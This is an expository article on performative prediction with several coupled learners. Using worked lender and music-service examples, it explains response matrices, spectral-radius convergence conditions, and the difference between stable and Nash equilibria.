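# Coupled learners: when several AI systems retrain on data that the others have shaped

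## How a deployed model changes the data it is trained on

Machine-learning systems learn from past records to make predictions about new cases. When people or institutions act on those predictions, they change the new cases, and so change the records from which the next version of the system will learn. Performative prediction is learning in which the deployed model changes the distribution of the data that the learner later trains and tests on. A learner here is a system whose operator keeps updating its parameters from data that arrive after deployment. Learners are coupled when their deployed models change one another's training data. For a single learner, the theory gives fairly exact conditions under which repeated updating converges. It is an open question whether coupled learners oscillate, diverge or behave chaotically where one of them alone would have converged.

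The usual example is a bank that predicts loan defaults, which comes from the paper that founded the field, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). When the bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect in the same example. Applicants who know that a model is assessing them rearrange their finances, for instance by changing how they pay their bills. The bank might handle the interest-rate effect by making its predictions conditional on the rate. The rearranged finances are harder to handle because they break the correlations that the model learned.

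If a second bank serves the same applicants, each bank's model can change the data the other is trained on, even if the banks never exchange data. An applicant who closes two credit cards to meet the first bank's criteria brings the same altered record to the second, whose model was trained on people who had not closed any. When the second bank retrains, applicants adapt to its new rule, and their records change again at the first bank.

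The concern that predictions can change what they predict is older than machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Predictions can also make themselves come true. A video site that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently and gets the click, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and fills it, so the prediction is self-negating. The effect of retraining depends a good deal on which kind of prediction the model makes.

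### Stable points and points of lowest loss

The theory centres on the distribution map, the rule that gives the data distribution produced by each deployed model. In its basic form, the distribution depends only on the current model, so the same model yields the same distribution whenever the learner deploys it. Real borrowers remember the past, and some extensions of the theory let the data depend on the whole history of deployments. The best response to a deployed model is the model that minimises the learner's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) on the data that the deployed model produces. In each round of repeated retraining, the learner deploys the current best response, collects new data and computes a new best response.

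Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these terms with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a toy lender. Half the applicants have many open credit lines and half have few. The lender scores the default risk of the first group at 1/2 + w and that of the second at 1/2 − w, so the model is a single number, w. If nobody acted on the scores, the true risks would be 1/2 + 0.2 and 1/2 − 0.2, a spread of 0.2 on either side of 1/2. But the lender uses the scores to set interest rates, which changes the true spread to 0.2 + 0.2w. With squared loss, the best response is to set w equal to the true spread. The first model, fitted to the old records, has w = 0.2. Deploying it raises the true spread to 0.24. The next model raises it to 0.248, the one after that to 0.2496, and the sequence converges to 0.25. At 0.25 the predicted and true spreads are equal, so retraining returns the model already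 in place, which makes 0.25 a stable point.

If the lender computed the loss of every possible w on the data that w would itself produce, it would find the minimum at w = 1/3. The average squared loss there is 0.183, against 0.1875 at the stable point. Yet the model with w = 1/3 is wrong about both groups. It scores the risky group at 83% when 77% of that group defaults. Its loss is lower because the risky group's default rate has risen from 75% at the stable point, which makes the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Repeated retraining only does what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, which means fitting the data as they stand. They distinguish this from steering, which means pushing the data towards a distribution that is easier to fit.

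The model with the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces is called "performatively optimal". Such a model is more desirable than one that is merely stable, but harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a learner can check whether a model is stable with data from one deployment, by refitting and seeing whether anything changes. To certify that a model is optimal, the learner would have to know how the population would have responded to every other model it could have deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a learner sees there never contradict its model, though a better one may exist. Stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to deployment and the loss curves sharply, and Perdomo and colleagues give a bound on the distance.

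### The gain per round

Whether retraining arrives at a stable point depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, written ε, measures how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is here the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability, as if it were soil, to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness, β, measures how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. Curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum, that is, how much slope builds up for each unit that the parameters stray from the best fit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, from any start, if

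εβ/γ < 1.

The product εβ/γ acts as a gain on the difference between two deployed models. If the models are one unit apart, their data differ by at most ε. At the parameters that minimize the loss on the first data set, the loss on the second then has a slope of at most εβ. Each unit the parameters move toward the second minimum cancels at least γ of that slope, so the two minima, which are the best responses to the two models, are at most εβ/γ apart. If the gain is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains with a gain of 0.5, while up to 35% may remain with a gain of 0.9.

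When a model is retrained on data it has influenced, a loss with too little curvature can prevent convergence, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it only slows training. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that is linear in the parameter, so γ is zero, and the retrained model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

### One learner can oscillate alone

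The simplest system with a gain has one parameter. Let the loss be squared error and let the outcome be b + cw whenever the lender, forecaster or whoever it is has deployed w. The best response is then

w′ = b + cw,

and the gain is the absolute value of c, because β and γ are equal for squared loss. The stable point is b/(1 − c). Each round multiplies the deviation from it by c. With b = 1 and a first model of 0, four values of c give four different histories.

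| c | Deployed models, round by round | Stable point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 | steady approach |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | 0.667 | alternation that dies out |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 | permanent alternation |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, … | −5 | divergence |

A positive c stands for self-fulfilling predictions and a negative c for self-negating ones. The navigation service belongs in the second and third rows. It predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers fill it. The service then learns that the road is slow, and drivers avoid it. At c = −1 this cycle repeats indefinitely, even with only one learner. Oscillation in a system of many learners is therefore not enough to show that their coupling caused it.

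The third row also shows that a stable point can exist without retraining leading to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that some public forecast will come true after it is published, provided that the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. Simon plotted the outcome against the forecast as a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. Such a curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point forecast and outcome agree. In the third row the forecast 0.5 would come true, but retraining overshoots it every time. At c = 1 no stable point exists, and the model grows by b each round without end.

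Continuity also often fails in practice, because institutions act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data on Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold receive extra help. The real chance of graduating jumps at that threshold, and no finite ε can describe the jump. In a simpler example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 if it predicts less. There is no stable point, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

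Perdomo and colleagues tested the condition εβ/γ < 1 on a simulated lender, using 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set. They let applicants shift three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, by an amount proportional to the lender's weights on those features. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε, but for large ε it diverged, or oscillated in a version with only two features. Only one of the values they tried, ε = 0.01, met the condition. They also ran a gentler procedure that takes a single step down the slope of the loss each round. It converged for small ε, although none of the values met the stricter condition under which they had proved it would converge. The threshold of 1 is a worst-case guarantee, so a system above it may well be stable. The experiment is limited as evidence about lending because the records were real but the applicants'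 reactions came from a formula.

Above the threshold, there is probably no efficient general method for finding a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo report a recent proof that the problem can be PPAD-hard, like other equilibrium problems with no known efficient algorithm. They also found that if a no-regret learner picks at random among the models it has produced so far, the mixture is stable on average, whatever the distribution map. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The third row of the table illustrates why this helps. A learner that refits on only the newest data alternates between 0 and 1, while one that refits on all the data so far deploys 0, then 1, then 0.5, and stays there. In general, though, the guarantee covers only the mixture, and the individual models may keep changing.

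### Two lenders, and two kinds of equilibrium

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the framework to several learners, using banks, colleges and ride-hailing platforms as examples. The distribution map now takes all the deployed models as input and may give each learner a different distribution. For example, two colleges may have different pools of applicants, whereas navigation services collect data on the same roads. In joint repeated retraining, each learner computes its best response on its own data, and all the learners deploy these responses at the same time.

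A stable equilibrium is a set of deployed models in which each model is already the best fit to the data they jointly produce. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion from game theory, no learner could lower its loss by changing its model while the others keep theirs, even after accounting for how the change would affect the data. Narang and colleagues make the difference exact by splitting the slope of a learner's loss into two parts. P comes from how well the model fits the present data, and Q comes from how the data would shift if the model changed. For every learner, P is zero at a stable equilibrium (given convex losses), and P + Q is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

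The stable and Nash equilibria differ in a two-lender version of the toy example. Both lenders serve the same borrowers, and each has half the single lender's influence, so the true spread is 0.2 + 0.1w₁ + 0.1w₂. At the stable equilibrium, both lenders are at 0.25, as before, with a loss of 0.1875 each. P is zero there but Q is −0.05, so either lender could still lower its loss by scoring more extremely, because the resulting interest rates would make borrowers more predictable. At the Nash equilibrium, both are at 0.286, with a loss of 0.1847 each. If the lenders agreed to minimise their combined loss, both would choose 1/3, as the single optimal lender did. Each lender acting alone stops short of that because part of the benefit of making borrowers more predictable goes to the other.

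When ordinary retraining converges, it reaches a stable equilibrium, because it leaves out Q. To aim for a Nash equilibrium, a learner must estimate how the population reacts to its own model. Narang and colleagues can guarantee finding a Nash equilibrium only under conditions they call "quite restrictive", and their guarantee for joint retraining also has conditions. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that several learners predicting the same outcome can shift from stable to chaotic behavior.

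### From one gain to a matrix of them

With one learner a single number, c, decides what becomes of a deviation. With two learners there are four such numbers, because each learner's best response can move with either deployed model. Together they form the response matrix: the signed numbers saying how far each best response moves when each deployed model moves by one unit. Suppose that each lender's rates now weigh more heavily on its own customers, so that its best response moves by 0.3 when its own model moves by one unit and by 0.2 when the other lender's does:

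| | Lender 1's model moves by 1 | Lender 2's model moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 1's best response moves by | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Lender 2's best response moves by | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If both lenders start one unit above their stable equilibrium, each is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 above it after one round of retraining and 0.25 above it after two. If one starts a unit above and the other a unit below, the deviations shrink to 0.1 and −0.1 after one round. In each case, retraining multiplies both deviations by the same factor. A pattern of deviations with this property is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor (0.5 for the first pattern and 0.1 for the second) is its eigenvalue.

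Any other deviation is a combination of these two patterns. If lender 1 starts one unit off equilibrium and lender 2 starts exactly at it, the deviation is half of the first pattern plus half of the second. The two lenders' deviations in the following rounds are 0.3 and 0.2, then 0.13 and 0.12, then 0.063 and 0.062. The second pattern fades almost at once, while the first halves each round. In the long run, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value determines how fast deviations shrink or grow. That absolute value is called the spectral radius, and it plays the same role for a matrix as the size of c does for a single learner. If retraining follows a linear rule, deviations die out from every start when the spectral radius is below 1. For a smooth non-linear rule, the same holds for small deviations around a stable equilibrium. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026)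 bases its convergence condition for several learners on a number of this kind.

A negative eigenvalue makes its pattern change sign every round, as c = −0.5 did. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs. The deviation then passes from one learner to the other and back, so the deployed models circle their equilibrium. The eigenvalues' absolute value still determines whether the circles shrink or grow. A single learner with one parameter cannot circle under a linear rule, because it can only approach its equilibrium, alternate around it or move away from it.

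## What it means for coupling to add instability

"Instability" can refer to several outcomes that do different kinds of harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), for example, groups feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions and shifting data under "destabilising dynamics". With coupled learners, it helps to distinguish five outcomes, because coupling can cause one of them without the others.

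### Five outcomes

When models diverge, each round of retraining takes them further from their equilibrium. Few real models can do this forever. Eventually they reach a limit, such as the maximum of 1 for a predicted default risk, or somebody intervenes. In a lasting oscillation, the models keep returning to the same values, as the single learner with c = −1 did.

Chaos resembles an oscillation that never repeats. Piliouras and Yu proved a formal kind called Li–Yorke chaos, which requires uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating, forever. In their model, predictions are self-negating, and each learner takes one step down the slope of its loss per round instead of refitting completely. Their simplest simulation has a single free number between 0 and 1, with an equilibrium at 0.7. With a large step, a model that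 starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and both the model and its loss continue to behave chaotically. With a small enough step, the model settles at 0.7. A linear update rule cannot produce chaos.

A fourth outcome is a temporary surge, in which deviations grow before they die out. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated a system of 100 learners with a spectral radius of 0.5, which guarantees that deviations eventually vanish, but they still grew at first. Later convergence would be little help to a lender that went bankrupt during the surge.

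In the last outcome, the learners settle without visible disturbance, but on a bad equilibrium. Suppose a video site predicts the chance w that a visitor will watch a clip, and the site's promotion of the clip makes the true chance 1/2 + 0.8(w − 1/2). A model that starts at 0.9 retrains to 0.82, then 0.756, and converges to 1/2. Its average squared loss rises from 0.154 to 0.189 to 0.211, and eventually to 0.25. A model that always predicted 1 would have a loss of only 0.1, because nine visitors in ten would then watch. The equilibrium is the worst model available, since a prediction of 1/2 makes visitors as hard to predict as a coin toss. The same thing happens if two sites share the influence equally, with 0.4 each. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, stable models can have the highest loss of all.

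A learner's excess loss is its loss minus the loss of the best model for the environment it actually faces. Excess loss is zero at every stable equilibrium, so it does not reveal whether the equilibrium is bad. Learners can also fail to converge when the equilibrium is good. In Piliouras and Yu's model, the equilibrium has the lowest total loss that the learners could achieve together, but chaos keeps them from reaching it.

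Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for no-regret learners holds for any number of them, but it covers only the mixture of past models, so it does not rule out lasting oscillation.

### Three things to compare coupled learners with

A claim that coupling adds instability is a comparison, and its truth depends on what the coupled learners are compared with.

In one baseline, a single learner retrains while all the other deployed models stay fixed. The learner settles if its effect on its own best response, which is one entry of the response matrix, lies between −1 and 1. This baseline is close to current practice because, as Hammond and colleagues observe, developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

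Another baseline retrains all the models but gives them a single, myopic owner. Each round, this owner refits every model to the latest data without anticipating how the new models will change those data. The owner gets exactly the same sequence of models as separate owners would, because of a property that Narang and colleagues call separability and regard as the typical case. Each learner's loss depends on its own model and its own data, and the other models matter only because they change the data. Once the last deployments have fixed the data, each retraining problem contains only one learner's parameters. An owner who minimises the sum of the losses therefore minimises each loss separately, as separate owners would.

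The equivalence also runs the other way. Take one learner with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that predicts two outcomes. Let the averages of the outcomes be

b₁ + r₁₁w₁ + r₁₂w₂ and b₂ + r₂₁w₁ + r₂₂w₂.

With squared loss, the best response sets each parameter equal to the corresponding average. The response matrix then consists of the four numbers r₁₁, r₁₂, r₂₁ and r₂₂, which can take any values. A single learner with two parameters can therefore do anything that two coupled linear learners can, including moving in circles.

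Chaos fits the same pattern. In Piliouras and Yu's model, learners that start from the same model and take steps of the same size follow exactly the path of one learner with their combined influence. Their theorem therefore also covers a single learner with enough influence, and the chaotic simulation described above can be read as one learner or as many. So chaos among coupled learners is not evidence that separate ownership caused it. The equivalence fails, however, if a single owner merges the models into one, pools their data, or retrains them on a different schedule.

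The remaining baseline is an owner with foresight, who chooses the set of models with the lowest total loss on the data those models would produce. If the owner knows the distribution map, it can deploy that set once and never retrain. Coupled learners can have a higher total loss than this baseline even when they converge. The two lenders, for example, settled at 0.25, although both would have had a lower loss at 1/3. Narang and colleagues say it is an open question how stable equilibria and Nash equilibria compare with this optimum in general.

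### Four pairs of learners

Two learners are enough to show the difference between retraining with frozen neighbours and retraining together. An example is a large music service (learner 1) and a small one for enthusiasts (learner 2). Each predicts demand for a genre and promotes the genre accordingly, which changes demand on both services. In the response matrix [[a, b], [c, d]], the first row gives the effects on learner 1's best response and the second row gives the effects on learner 2's. The entries a and d are each learner's effect on itself, b is the small service's effect on the large one, and c is the large service's effect on the small one.

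In the table, learner 1 starts one unit above its equilibrium and learner 2 starts at its own. The first and last rows show what learner 1 would do if learner 2 stayed frozen.

| Response matrix | Spectral radius | Learner 1's deviation in rounds 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| learner 1 alone, a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 |
| [[0.5, 0.6], [0.6, 0.5]] | 1.1 | 1, 0.50, 0.61, 0.67, 0.73, 0.81, 0.89 |
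| [[0.5, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.5]] | 0.78 | 1, 0.50, −0.11, −0.42, −0.35, −0.09, 0.12 |
| [[0.5, 0.9], [−0.9, 0.5]] | 1.03 | 1, 0.50, −0.56, −1.09, −0.50, 0.66, 1.19 |
| [[1.2, 1], [−0.5, 0]] | 0.71 | 1, 1.20, 0.94, 0.53, 0.16, −0.07, −0.16 |
| learner 1 alone, a = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1, 1.20, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07, 2.49, 2.99 |

In the matrix [[0.5, 0.6], [0.6, 0.5]], promotion on either service raises demand on both. Either service alone would halve its error every round. But if both predictions are one unit too high, each service sees demand that is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 units too high, and the shared error grows by 10% a round. This growth is hard to see at first if only learner 1 starts with an error. Its error falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first round, just as it would if learner 2 were frozen, and only exceeds its original size in the eighth round.

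If the enthusiasts instead avoid whatever the large service promotes, while the large service's listeners still follow the enthusiasts, one entry changes sign and the matrix becomes [[0.5, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.5]]. When the large service overestimates demand, demand falls on the small one, which then lowers its prediction. That reduces demand on the large service. The models spiral inwards, and each turn takes about seven rounds, after which less than a fifth of the original deviation is left.

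These two matrices differ only in a sign, so any condition that ignores signs gives the same result for both. Mahrous and Di Pietro's condition uses the reflexivity matrix, which contains upper bounds on the sizes of the effects. Both pairs have the same reflexivity matrix, with a spectral radius of 1.1, so neither meets the condition, even though one of them settles. Mahrous and Di Pietro warn that failing the condition is not enough to diagnose instability.

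Learners can fail to settle even when one cross-effect is negative. If the cross-effects grow in size from 0.6 to 0.9, as in [[0.5, 0.9], [−0.9, 0.5]], each correction overshoots. The models still circle, now with a turn of about six rounds, but the circle widens by 3% a round and doubles in about 24 rounds. Either service would still settle if the other stopped retraining. With cross-effects of about 0.87, the circle keeps its size indefinitely. Under a linear rule, a lasting cycle needs this exact balance. In a real system, limits on the models can stop a spiral from growing and turn it into a lasting cycle over a much wider range of values. Cross-effects often have opposite signs when the learners' aims are directly opposed.

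In the matrix [[1.2, 1], [−0.5, 0]], coupling makes the large service settle, although it would diverge on its own. If the large service overestimates its demand, the prediction raises that demand by more than the overestimate. The small service's predictions don't affect its own data, but its demand falls by half a unit for each unit of the large service's prediction. One round later, that fall lowers the large service's demand by the same amount. After five rounds, the large service's deviation is below a tenth of a unit, whereas alone it would have reached 2.49.

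### The loop between two learners

All four results follow from one equation. The eigenvalues λ of the matrix [[a, b], [c, d]] are the solutions of

λ² − (a + d)λ + (ad − bc) = 0.

The cross-effects b and c appear only as the product bc, which measures what happens to a disturbance that travels from one learner to the other and back. If bc is positive, the disturbance returns with the same sign and reinforces itself, and if bc is negative, it returns with the opposite sign. Two negative cross-effects make a positive product, so [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.6, 0.5]] diverges just as fast as the version with two positive ones. The only difference is that one model ends up too high and the other too low.

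When both own effects are 0.5, deviations die out if bc lies between −0.75 and 0.25. In the three examples bc is 0.36, −0.36 and −0.81, so only the second is in range. These learners remain stable under about three times as much opposing feedback as reinforcing feedback. When the own effects are 1.2 and 0, bc has to lie between −1 and −0.2, and in the example it is −0.5. A weaker loop cannot stabilize the large service, and a stronger one makes it overcorrect.

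If influence runs in only one direction, b or c is zero, so their product is zero. The eigenvalues are then the two own effects, and coupling cannot change whether the learners settle in the long run. A service that copies another's trends without affecting them may inherit its fluctuations or surge temporarily, but it cannot start a divergence that neither service would have had alone. The same principle holds for three or more learners, but there are more loops to count, including those that pass through several models before returning.

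Coupling can therefore add or remove instability, compared with learners whose neighbours are frozen. The outcome depends on both the signs and the sizes of the effects around the loop, so knowing only how strongly each model affects the other is not enough to predict it. Compared with a myopic single owner, coupling changes nothing in any of the four pairs.

### What separate owners cannot see or control

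A myopic single owner would do no better, so separate ownership must matter for another reason. The most obvious is that each owner can observe and change only part of the loop. In the pair that diverges at 10% a round, either owner can test its model by changing the model's predictions slightly and refitting to the data that follow. It will measure an own effect of 0.5 and correctly conclude that its model would settle if nothing else changed. The test doesn't reveal the other three entries in the matrix. A single owner could measure all four by changing each model in turn and recording the effect on both.

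Separate owners could do something similar if they cooperated. Narang and colleagues propose a procedure in which every learner adds small random changes to its model and compares the data with and without them to estimate how the data respond. The procedure assumes that this response is linear. It also requires each learner to know all the others' random changes, because otherwise it could not tell whose change had moved its data. Few competing lenders or music services have an obvious reason to share this information.

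Without deliberate experiments, the measurement is even harder. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that each entry of their matrix is counterfactual, since it describes how one learner's data would have responded to a model that another learner did not deploy. Researchers can also easily mistake an event that affects every learner for influence between learners. If a festival raises demand for a genre on both services, the services' predictions will rise together even if neither affects the other.

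Sharing information would not solve every problem. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems with a spectral radius slightly above 1, at 1 + ε, in which a hidden factor determines which of two widely separated equilibria is the real one. The observations are so noisy that no learner can reliably tell which for about 1/(2ε) rounds, or about 50 rounds when ε = 0.01. During that time, excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof holds even for a central learner that sees every model and every observation, so the losses come from noise and feedback that a single owner would also face. They built this family of systems specially, and do not claim that every system above the threshold is this hard to learn.

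Another difficulty is that the owner who can fix a loop may not be the one who benefits most. Mahrous and Di Pietro discuss a penalty that keeps each new model close to a fixed reference model. The penalty adds curvature to the loss and so shrinks every entry in that learner's row of the matrix. In the diverging pair, the learners settle if both owners add a little over 10% to the curvature of their losses, or if either owner alone adds a little over 22%. But the penalty changes what the model is optimised for, and usually moves the equilibrium too. An owner who acts alone compromises its own model's objective, while the other service gains stability without doing so.

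The same arithmetic makes blame hard to assign. Halving either cross-effect in that pair would lower the product from 0.36 to 0.18, which is inside the stable range. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that the system would have settled if the other service had affected theirs less. Hammond and colleagues list diffusion of accountability among the ethical problems of systems with many AI agents, along with the question of who is liable for harm that no single system caused.

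When different owners control the services, a cautious decision by one of them can be harmful. In the pair [[1.2, 1], [−0.5, 0]], the small service's owner might notice that its predictions keep moving and stop retraining until the market calms down. The small service's model would pass any test in isolation, since its effect on itself is zero. But its retraining was restraining the large service, whose error would now grow by 20% a round.

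## When joint retraining is guaranteed to settle

Owners who see only part of a loop cannot calculate its eigenvalues, but they may be able to bound how strongly the learners react. Two theorems guarantee that joint retraining converges if these bounds are low enough. Narang and colleagues combine all the reactions into one number, while Mahrous and Di Pietro keep a separate number for each pair of learners. Learners that fail both conditions may still settle.

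### One number for all the learners

A single learner has a gain of εβ/γ, and retraining converges if the gain is below 1. Narang and colleagues give each of several learners a ratio of the same form, r = εβ/γ. Smoothness β and curvature γ mean what they did before. Sensitivity ε is now the furthest that the learner's data can move when the whole set of deployed models moves by one unit, where the distance between two sets is the root of the summed squares of the individual moves. Joint retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium, from any start, if

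√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1.

With a ratio of 0.4 each, six learners meet the condition at 0.98 and seven fail it at 1.06.

The proof extends the argument for one learner. If two sets of deployed models are a distance d apart, learner i's best responses to them are at most rᵢd apart. The shifts of all the learners combine by Pythagoras's rule, so the two sets of best responses are at most √(r₁² + … + rₙ²) × d apart. If that square root is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two sets of models closer together by at least that factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one set of models, the equilibrium, unchanged and that the learners approach it. Where the condition fails, there may be no equilibrium, as Narang and colleagues note. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026), which builds on this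 result, points out that with one learner the condition reduces to the familiar one on a single gain.

This form of the condition applies when each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data. Narang and colleagues also prove a version for losses that depend directly on the other models. It is slightly stricter because it uses one curvature constant for all the learners. Suppose two lenders each have εβ = 0.6, with curvatures of 1 and 0.8. Using each lender's own curvature gives 0.96, which meets the condition, while using the lower curvature for both gives 1.06, which does not.

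The bound can be close to the actual rate at which errors shrink. Suppose two ride-hailing platforms forecast demand and raise their prices when they expect more of it. For each unit that a platform raises its forecast, its own demand falls by 0.4 and its rival's rises by 0.3, because passengers compare prices. With squared loss, each platform's ratio is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the combined measure is 0.71. If both forecasts start one unit too high, they are only 0.1 too low after one round. But if one starts a unit too high and the other a unit too low, the errors change sign each round and shrink to 0.7 and then 0.49, almost exactly matching the guaranteed factor of 0.71 per round.

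Narang and colleagues ran an experiment on a ride-share market generated from several platforms' data. Their experiments were partly meant to compare stable and Nash equilibria with the best joint outcome, a question their theory leaves open. Because the market is partly simulated, the experiment is better evidence about the algorithms than about how real passengers respond to two competing forecasts.

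The condition's main weakness is that a learner's ratio doesn't show whose models the learner is reacting to. If each of the seven learners with ratios of 0.4 has data that depend only on its own model, there is no coupling and every error shrinks by 60% a round, yet the combined measure is still 1.06. If each learner's data instead respond equally to all seven models, by 0.151 per unit of change in each, the individual ratios are still 0.4, because √(7 × 0.151²) = 0.4. But when all seven models are one unit too high, every best response is 7 × 0.151 = 1.06 units too high, so the learners diverge. Because both groups have the same seven ratios, a condition that uses only those ratios can't guarantee that the first group settles without wrongly guaranteeing the same for the second.

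Even when the combined measure is below 1, learners may need far more data if it is close to 1. Narang and colleagues describe repeated retraining as "largely a conceptual algorithm" because it requires an exact fit to the whole distribution. A practical learner draws samples and, after each one, adjusts its model slightly in the direction that reduces its error on that sample. They prove that this also leads to the equilibrium whenever the combined measure is below 1, provided the adjustments become smaller over time. Their bound on the number of samples is the usual one for data that do not react, multiplied by 1/(1 − measure)². With ratios of 0.4, two learners need at most about 5 times as many samples as they would on fixed data, and six learners at most about 2,450 times as many. These are worst cases, but the guarantee may be of little practical use when the measure is just below 1.

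The measure also limits how far the stable equilibrium can be from a Nash equilibrium. This bound too has 1 − measure in its denominator, so it becomes uninformative as the measure approaches 1.

### A number for each pair

Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the effect of each learner on each other learner separately, which keeps information that the combined measure discards. They define aᵢⱼ as the most that the slope of learner i's loss can change when learner j's model moves by one unit. Similarly, aᵢᵢ measures learner i's effect on itself.

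At learner i's best response to the present data, the slope of its loss is zero. If the deployed models then move by distances d₁, d₂ and so on, the data change, and the slope at that point can become at most aᵢ₁d₁ + aᵢ₂d₂ + …. To reach its new best response, the learner must bring the slope back to zero. Each unit of movement cancels at least γᵢ of slope, where γᵢ is the curvature of its loss. The best response therefore moves by at most

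(aᵢ₁/γᵢ)d₁ + (aᵢ₂/γᵢ)d₂ + ….

The reflexivity matrix has entries aᵢⱼ/γᵢ. Each entry is an upper bound on how far learner i's best response moves per unit change in learner j's model.

Because aᵢⱼ measures changes in slope directly, the derivation does not need the earth mover's distance. That distance can exaggerate a reaction, for example when applicants respond to a model by changing details that it ignores, which moves the data but not the best response. Mahrous and Di Pietro mention that *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) also gives a condition that avoids this distance, but they group it with the conditions that use one number for all the learners.

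For example, suppose a local lender's applicants pay close attention to a national bank's rules, while the bank hardly notices the local lender:

| | Local lender's model moves by 1 | National bank's model moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local lender's best response moves by at most | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| National bank's best response moves by at most | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose both models start one unit from equilibrium. After one round, the local lender is at most 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 units away and the bank is at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 units away. Applying the matrix again gives bounds of 1.13 and 0.43, and then 0.91 and 0.33. After t rounds, the bounds are the starting distances multiplied t times by the matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix shrinks any vector to zero if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, and here it is 0.78.

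The local lender's limit rises at first, so the ordinary distance to equilibrium can't be used to prove a steady approach. Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof uses a weighted distance instead. For a matrix without negative entries, the Perron–Frobenius theorem gives each learner a positive weight that takes account of how exposed it is to the others. In this example the weights are 2.83 for the local lender and 1 for the bank. The weighted distance is the larger of the two results when each limit is divided by its weight. It starts at 1, then drops to 0.6, 0.43 and 0.33, falling by at least 22% in every round. In general, if the spectral radius is below 1, some set of weights makes the distance shrink by at least a fixed percentage each round, which is what geometric convergence means. Banach's theorem again guarantees a single equilibrium, which the learners converge to from any start.

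The convergence guarantee also implies that each learner's excess loss, summed over all future rounds, is finite. The excess loss in a round grows at most with the square of the gap between the learner's deployed model and its current best response, and these gaps shrink geometrically. When retraining is imperfect, how close the models get to equilibrium depends on how quickly exact retraining would converge. Suppose each refit misses the true best response by up to 0.01 in the weighted distance. If exact retraining would halve the distance to equilibrium each round, the models end up within 0.02 of equilibrium. If it would shrink that distance by only 1% a round, they may stay a whole unit away.

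Convergence near the threshold can also be impractically slow. If each round multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.5, cutting that distance to a thousandth takes 10 rounds. With a factor of 0.9 it takes 66 rounds, and with 0.99 it takes 688, which is 57 years for learners that retrain monthly. In simulations of 100 learners, each affected by about 15 others, Mahrous and Di Pietro saw convergence slow sharply as the spectral radius approached 1. Systems with a spectral radius of 1.01 or 1.5 moved away from equilibrium. All the effects in these simulations were linear and none was negative, so the reflexivity matrix described them exactly. The simulations therefore illustrate the theorem, but they do not show how often real learners would settle despite failing the test.

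### The ring, and the price of dropping signs

The two conditions are easiest to compare when each learner has one parameter and squared loss, and all effects are linear and non-negative. Narang and colleagues' measure is then the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral radius. In this setting, any system that meets the older condition also meets the newer one.

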